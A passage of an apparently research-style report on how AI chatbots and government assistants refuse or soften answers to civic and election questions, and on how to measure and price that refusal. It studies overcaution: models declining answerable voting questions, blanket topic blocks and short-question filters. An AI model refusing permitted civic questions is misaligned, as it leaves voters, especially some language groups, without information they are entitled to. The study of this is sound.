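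When given no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a party's position and got a perfect score. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but lost points for sometimes answering from memory. Yet 93% of Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position, as did 79% of Qwen's. If GPT-5.4 would have been as accurate as Claude, it withheld about 13 right answers for every wrong one it avoided. But GPT-5.4 was following the prompt, which told the models to say so if they could not find the answer. Answers from memory would also be less reliable in an election held long after a model's training.

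The models also softened party rhetoric in 9% to 17% of replies, depending on the judge. In Germany, they softened the AfD's language the most. Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" reduced the softening more for the AfD than for any other party, which suggests that the models reacted partly to the name. The German pattern was largely absent in the Netherlands, although it appeared at about half strength when the models answered in English.

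The evidence on softening is weaker than the rest. The three judges were unanimous on it only 76% of the time, and a brief answer is likely to drop emphatic words anyway. An AI model had also rewritten the parties' statements before the test, more than doubling the density of words such as "massive" and "never". Some of what the judges counted as softening may therefore have brought the language closer to what the party wrote. Peters and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a statement had grown in the rewriting and how often models softened it. This is partly reassuring, but it tests the effect of added length, not added emphasis. Comparing the replies with the parties' original statements would show whether the models softened the parties' own language.

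## Measuring refused civic questions and estimating their cost

Reported error rates for filters and chatbots range from under 1% to 90%. Much of the spread comes from which items the testers chose and what they counted as acceptable.

| Test | Source of items | Standard for "acceptable" | Error rate | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finnell, 2001, in Becker's opinion** | Pages that library patrons requested | The filters' own categories | 5% to 15% of blocks | Broad library settings; no saved copies |
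| **Edelman and Janes, 2001** | Yahoo listings outside sexual categories, and similar pages | Useful to a library | 68% of a sample of blocked pages | Edelman was looking for mistakes |
| **Richardson and colleagues, 2002** | Results of 24 health searches | Health information | 1.4% to 24% of health sites | Researchers fixed the mix of topics |
| **Stark, 2006** | Random pages from search indexes | No nudity or mention of sex | 0.7% to 24% of clean pages, for four filters | Leaves out sexual-health pages |
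| **Open Rights Group, 2019** | About 9,000 Scottish charity sites | Any charity's site | 0.6% of sites | Counts a block by any one provider |
| **Romano and colleagues, 2024** | 100 questions by the auditors, in ten languages | None; the auditors favored blocking | 50% and 54% of questions | Some questions a company could fairly decline |
| **Reuters Institute, 2024** | 100 questions from fact-checkers and election guides | Has a verifiable answer | 90% of questions, for Gemini | Ten days of one campaign |
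| **Dai and colleagues, 2025** | 3,121 Wikipedia pages | Encyclopedia text | 1.2% to 3.9% of pages | Copying a page is not answering a question |
| **Jordan, 2026, on OR-Bench's hard subset** | AI-written prompts that sound dangerous | Votes by three AI models | 6% to 33% of prompts | Includes only prompts that models had refused |
| **de la Fuente and colleagues, 2026** | 150 voter questions, in English | Answers from official sources | None published; at most 1% | APIs for five of the six models |

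An average of these rates would be meaningless because the first two are shares of blocked pages, while most of the others are shares of acceptable items. None of the chatbot tests in the table used questions that real users had typed, and only de la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask. A better test would use real questions, have officials decide which ones deserve an answer, and put them to the app that voters use.

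### Three samples, kept apart

A tester could get real questions from a company's logs, from volunteers who donate their chats, or from the phone and email records of election offices. The mix of topics matters as much as the wording. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, 76% of those users looked for candidates' positions on issues, 71% checked things they had heard or read, and only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The ISD and States United audits concentrated on voting procedure and included no questions about candidates' positions, so they missed the most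 common use.

Frequently asked questions on state election websites would make a useful separate sample. Each question has an official answer, and together they cover what a state thinks voters need to know. But officials write them in official terms, and a voter who has moved may not know that their question is about "updating a registration record".

The third sample would be deliberately difficult prompts, such as who won the 2020 election, whether noncitizens vote, and whether a voter may return a neighbor's ballot. Their refusal rate should not be averaged with the others. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of 1,000 real questions, 1% of 500 official ones and 20% of 500 difficult ones. The pooled rate is 5.75%. If the tester adds 500 more difficult prompts, it rises to 8.6%, although the chatbot has not changed.

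### Who decides what deserves an answer

Two election officials from the relevant state should label each prompt before anyone sends it to the chatbot. They would need at least four labels: "answer", "refer to an official tool" (as with the nearest polling place), "decline", and "missing a fact that the answer depends on". The officials should also record and date the correct answer, because courts and legislatures change voting rules during campaigns.

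Officials have a stake in referral. They run the websites that referrals send people to, and they get the blame when a voter arrives with bad information, so they may prefer a link where a voter would prefer an answer. Having librarians or ordinary voters label some of the same prompts would show how much this matters. The tester can then publish the over-refusal rate under each standard, as Biek did for the Tacoma library.

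### Running the test in the app

Collecting replies to 3,000 questions by hand from one consumer app in one language would take 100 hours, at two minutes a question. The work is still worthwhile because an API test can miss a block like Google's in 2024.

States United compared Google's AI search results in a private browsing session with those in an account that had a history of election-skeptic browsing. All 79 responses to the skeptic account were bare lists of links. This doesn't establish that Google treated that user differently, because the group collected those responses after Google had begun replacing summaries with lists, and the private session often got lists in the same period. Running each search in both the account and the private session on the same day would have separated the effect of browsing history from that of the date.

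Repeating questions reveals refusals that come and go, but it is a poor substitute for asking more questions. If a tester sends *m* questions *n* times each, the replies are worth about

*mn* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating the overall rate. Here *ρ* is the correlation between repeats of the same question. It is 1 if the chatbot treats a question the same way every time and 0 if every refusal is a fresh toss of a coin. With *ρ* at 0.5, sending 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 replies that are worth only about 545. As with AI Watchman, it is cheaper to repeat only some questions many times: those with mixed results on two different days, and a random selection of those the chatbot answered both times.

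Finally, the tester should archive every reply in full, with its links, the date, the location, the account and the app version. Others could then check the labels, which they can't do with Finnell's results, or relabel the replies using a different standard. An archive can also reveal changes nobody was looking for. In States United's data, Google's summaries averaged about 225 words before the change, and the lists that replaced them had nine.

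### How many questions

If a chatbot refuses none of *n* questions, the highest refusal rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. If it refuses a share *r*, the margin of error is about 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

| Questions | Highest plausible rate after no refusals | Margin around a measured rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1.0% | ±1.6 points |
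| **1,000** | 0.3% | ±0.9 points |
| **3,000** | 0.1% | ±0.5 points |
| **12,000** | 0.025% | ±0.25 points |

Three hundred questions are enough to rule out a block like Gemini's in 2024, but too few to distinguish a 1% refusal rate from a 3% rate. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model 150 ordinary English questions, so even a model that refused none could have had a true refusal rate of 2%.

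Comparing refusal rates between groups takes more questions. If 10% of a sample of 3,000 questions are in Spanish, the Spanish refusal rate is based on only 300. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 4%, a tester needs about 1,140 questions in each language. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 in each. Asking the same questions in both languages can reduce these numbers, as long as native speakers check the translations.

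All these figures assume that the questions are a random sample of what people ask. Adding more invented questions narrows the margin of error but doesn't make the sample more representative.

### What government assistants publish

Governments that run chatbots for questions about public services have real users' questions and control over the whole system. The best documented of these chatbots is GOV.UK Chat, which the British Government Digital Service (GDS) built to answer only from guidance on the government's website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,500 questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas.

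A question to GOV.UK Chat can fail at several points. According to the October 2025 record published by DSIT, the British technology ministry, software first checks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the later stages. An AI model sorts questions by type, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions, and another checks each answer before the user sees it. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot can give a partial answer.

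GDS uses the share of questions answered as one of its measures of quality, and in March 2026 it reported that its chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. If that figure comes from the 1,338 in-scope questions that the team reviewed in the app pilot, its margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. Some of the 12% that went unanswered were probably vague questions or failed searches rather than refusals, but those users still got no answer. During the website pilot, the team noticed that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how people had phrased their questions, so the team added clarifying questions.

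GDS published the 88% figure, which is more than most companies do, but did not break it down by cause, topic, language or type of user. It also counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into inappropriate replies and said its guardrails stopped them all, but did not say how many innocent questions the same guardrails blocked. The attempts were about 1.9% of all questions, so a guardrail that wrongly blocked 2% of the rest would have stopped about as many innocent questions as attacks.

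Outsiders could not easily fill this gap. According to DSIT's record, the test sets are not public. The system stores questions for 12 months, but only after they pass the check for personal data, so there is apparently no text to review for those that fail. This protects users' privacy, but a daily count of rejections would not reveal anything personal. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), written after the chatbot became available to all users of the app, gives no figures on declined questions either.

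Canada has tested a similar service, AI Answers. Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports three trials with 7,851 questions, about 30% of which experts evaluated. Accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7%, and in the last trial it was nearly the same in English and French. The office published no rate of declined questions, but Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025) explains that the service blocked questions containing personal information. In June 2025, 12% of questions were one or two words long, and in July the team began blocking very short questions and offering instructions and a search option instead. A rule like this could turn away one question in eight until people learn to type more, and it probably affects people with weak English or French the most.

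*Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a test of Portuguese government chatbots with two sets of questions, one they should answer and one they should decline. This is the right structure, but the researchers had to prompt the existing gov.pt chatbot by hand and used only 61 of the questions it should decline. They scored its answers to the legitimate questions at about 4 out of 5. Such a score cannot distinguish a refusal from a poor answer, so anyone counting refusals would need the replies themselves.

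### A formula for the cost

The cost of over-refusal is a sum over groups of users:

cost = Σ *Q* × *r* × (1 − *s*) × *L*.

For each group, *Q* is the number of acceptable civic queries, *r* is the over-refusal rate, *s* is the chance of substitution, as in the library formula, and *L* is the average loss when someone does not find the answer.

In a hypothetical election, people ask chatbots 10 million acceptable questions about how to vote. The chatbots refuse 2% of them, or 200,000, and in 30% of those cases, or 60,000, the user never finds the answer. If each of these 60,000 questions comes from a different person and going without the answer lowers that person's chance of voting by one percentage point, the refusals reduce expected turnout by 600 votes. In the other 140,000 cases, users find the answer elsewhere. If each search takes two minutes, they spend about 4,700 hours in total.

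The average can hide a disparate impact. Suppose one group asks 10% of the questions and has 6.5% of them refused, while everyone else has 1.5% refused. That group receives 65,000 of the 200,000 refusals, or about a third. If half of its refused users fail to find the answer, compared with 30% of the others, the group has about 45% of the unmet needs. A sample of about 240 questions from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference in refusal rates.

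### Subtracting the errors avoided

Some of the refused questions would have received wrong answers. If an answer would be right with probability *p*, a right one is worth *V* and a wrong one does harm *H*, withholding the answer pays only when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *pV*.

If an answer has a 90% chance of being right (*p* = 0.9), refusing is better only when the harm of a wrong answer is more than nine times the value of a right one. Tests of real systems give very different thresholds.

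The office of Canada's Auditor General, Karen Hogan, asked Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, six tax questions. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that Charlie answered two correctly, while other public AI tools got five right.

| System | Right answers | Harm needed to justify withholding, as a multiple of *V* |
|---|---|---|
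| **Charlie** | 33% | 0.5 |
| **Six models in the ISD test, Spanish** | 82% | 4.6 |
| **Other AI tools on Charlie's questions** | 83% | 5 |
| **Six models in the ISD test, English** | 88% | 7.3 |
| **GOV.UK Chat** | 90% | 9 |
| **AI Answers, third trial** | 96.7% | 29 |

In the ISD rows, incomplete answers count as right because their core was correct. GDS marked incomplete answers as inaccurate, and they made up many of its inaccurate answers, so GOV.UK Chat's threshold is probably higher than nine. The results from six questions are very rough. A tool that gets five of six right could have a true accuracy of 36% to nearly 100%, which puts the threshold anywhere from about 0.6 to over 200.

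By this rule, refusing to answer is easier to justify in Spanish than in English. A company that followed the rule would refuse Spanish speakers more often because its Spanish answers are worse. Improving those answers would remove the reason to refuse.

The relevant *p* is the accuracy on the questions a guardrail stops, which may be harder than average. GDS argues that where guidance is limited, a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. A chatbot that gets 90% of its answers right overall can be consistent with this principle, as long as it withholds mainly the answers likely to be wrong. A rule that blocks a whole subject withholds answers regardless of how likely they are to be wrong.

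Both *V* and *H* have to be measured from what happens after a refusal, so substitution affects both. In the illustration, at *p* = 0.9, the 200,000 refusals withhold 180,000 right answers and prevent 20,000 wrong ones. Refusing leaves 60,000 people uninformed, whereas answering would have left 20,000 misinformed. If a wrong answer also lowers turnout by one point, answering would have lost 200 votes, so the net loss from refusing falls from 600 votes to 400. At three points, the two policies lose the same number of votes.

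The three-point and ninefold figures are consistent. Because 70% of refused users find the answer anyway, a right answer from the chatbot raises turnout by only 0.3 points on average compared with a refusal. A wrong answer lowers it by 2.7 points compared with a refusal, which is nine times as much. When more refused users can find the answer elsewhere, refusals do less harm and the case for them is stronger. The case is weakest where people have no other source, but a wrong answer is also hardest to catch there.

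Instead of refusing, a chatbot can answer and link to the official page, as GOV.UK Chat does. If half the users who get a wrong answer check the link and notice the error, the harm needed to justify withholding at *p* = 0.9 doubles from 9 to 18 times the value of a right answer.

### How many people ask

The Pew survey covered 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, 2026. Its 8% figure corresponds to about 22 million of the roughly 270 million American adults, and about 9 million of those 22 million asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. Those 9 million people would produce ten million such questions if each asked slightly more than one, but nobody has published how many each person asks. The survey also ended more than two weeks before election day, and questions about where to vote probably peak later.

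Other surveys report higher numbers because their questions are broader. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots for political information, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes did. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) describes a poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. For Britain, Peters and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 election. The Anchor Change newsletter reports a later survey by the think tank Demos in which one in five British adults had used a chatbot or AI search to find information about elections.

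Many people who would not say they use a chatbot still see AI answers when they search. States United cites a Pew finding that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results. If a search company withholds those summaries for election questions, it affects many more people than the 8%, though they still see the ordinary results.

Usage also differs between groups, so *Q* has to be estimated for each group. Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and older. In the caucusai poll, young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan to use them this way. Language-specific refusals could therefore affect people who rely on chatbots more than average.

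Company logs would resolve most of this uncertainty. Microsoft's data include a few thousand election queries for each German state vote, but these are a poor guide because they cover one chatbot and a small electorate.

The illustration sets *r* at 2%, which is higher than the 2026 evidence supports for ordinary English questions about voting, since at most 1% of replies in the ISD test were refusals. The consumer apps could refuse more often, and no comparable figure exists for questions about candidates.

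### Whether people look elsewhere

Substitution is the term with the least direct evidence. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), 63% of Americans said it was easy to find information on how to register, down from 71% in 2024. These figures don't measure how many people would fail to find it, because some of the other 37% would manage with difficulty, and some people who call it easy might never look.

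Research on censorship suggests that small obstacles can matter a great deal when people are not already motivated. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around China's internet controls. Free access alone did not lead them to read politically sensitive news, but temporary encouragement to do so had a lasting effect. By contrast, Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that a visible loss can motivate people to get around censorship. When China abruptly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to evade the block and then reached other banned sites as well.

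An open refusal may have a higher *s* than a silent omission, because a voter who gets an open refusal is more like the Instagram users than a voter who gets a list of candidates with a name missing is. But unlike a library patron, a chatbot user can't ask staff to lift the block.

Redirection should help if people follow the links. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, tracked Americans' browsing and found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Most of those users may already have had their answer, and they would have more reason to click after a refusal, so 1% is probably far too low for redirections. The form of the redirection may matter too. Google's link-only replies in the States United test averaged 9.6 links, compared with 3.7 in its earlier summaries,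 but had no text to tell a voter which link was official. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service (GDS) concluded from its first trial that people whose questions it could not answer needed redirecting in different ways.

An experiment could measure *s* directly. Researchers would recruit people who have a real question about voting and randomly assign each person to receive an answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with one official link, or a list of ten links. A day later, they would ask each person for the answer, then give them the correct one well before any deadline. They would need about 290 people in each group to detect a drop from 30% to 20% in the share without an answer.

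### What an unmet need costs

For turnout, the closest evidence comes from changes to polling places. Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, studied Los Angeles County's decision to merge precincts for California's 2003 recall election, which moved many voters to a new location. Among those voters, voting at polling places fell by 3.03 percentage points, but absentee voting rose by 1.18 points, so overall turnout fell by 1.85 points. They attributed the fall to the effort of getting to the new place and the effort of finding it, and only the second resembles the effect of a refused question.

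Information can also raise turnout. In a 2006 election experiment, *Don't Forget to Vote* (Dale and Strauss, 2009) found that text-message reminders increased turnout by about 3 percentage points among people who were mostly newly registered. Reminders reach people who might have forgotten the election, while someone who asks a chatbot how to vote is already thinking about it. That person may be harder to discourage, or may be a first-time voter who gives up easily. One point is therefore a reasonable guess for the illustration, but no study of refusals supports it.

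A turnout figure also leaves out most of what people ask. A voter who cannot learn a candidate's position may still vote, but less well informed, and there is no accepted unit for measuring that loss. The cost of failing to answer public-service questions is easier to estimate, because people who get no answer often call instead. The British government's announcement *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* says that some of its call centers take around 100,000 calls a day and that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. In Canada's first trial, 22% of the people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. People who volunteer feedback are not typical users, so the true share could be much lower.

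The estimate is a product of four terms, so their uncertainties multiply. With 5 million queries, a refusal rate of 0.1%, 10% of refused users left without an answer and a turnout effect of half a percentage point, the estimate is about 3 lost votes. With 50 million queries, a refusal rate of 10%, 60% left without an answer and a turnout effect of three points, it is 90,000. The refusal rate contributes the most to this range, a factor of 100, and is also the term outsiders can measure most easily.

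### Losses that resist a number

Like the library formula, this one omits the loss to a candidate voters do not see. It also omits unequal treatment of candidates, which is unfair even if no vote changes.

Loss of trust is even harder to estimate. According to AP-NORC, 34% of Americans have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications of election results, and 32% have little or none. Some people in the second group might take a chatbot's refusal to say who won in 2020 as a sign that the result is in doubt. A confident wrong answer could also damage trust, so refusing does not necessarily do more harm than answering. Surveys before and after a refusal could measure a change in attitude, but converting that change into votes or money would require an arbitrary conversion rate.

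People whose questions are refused may also conclude that the subject is improper and stop asking about it. Companies could check their logs to see whether users ask fewer civic questions after a refusal. Each question that people no longer ask lowers *Q*, so the formula's estimate would fall as this loss grew.
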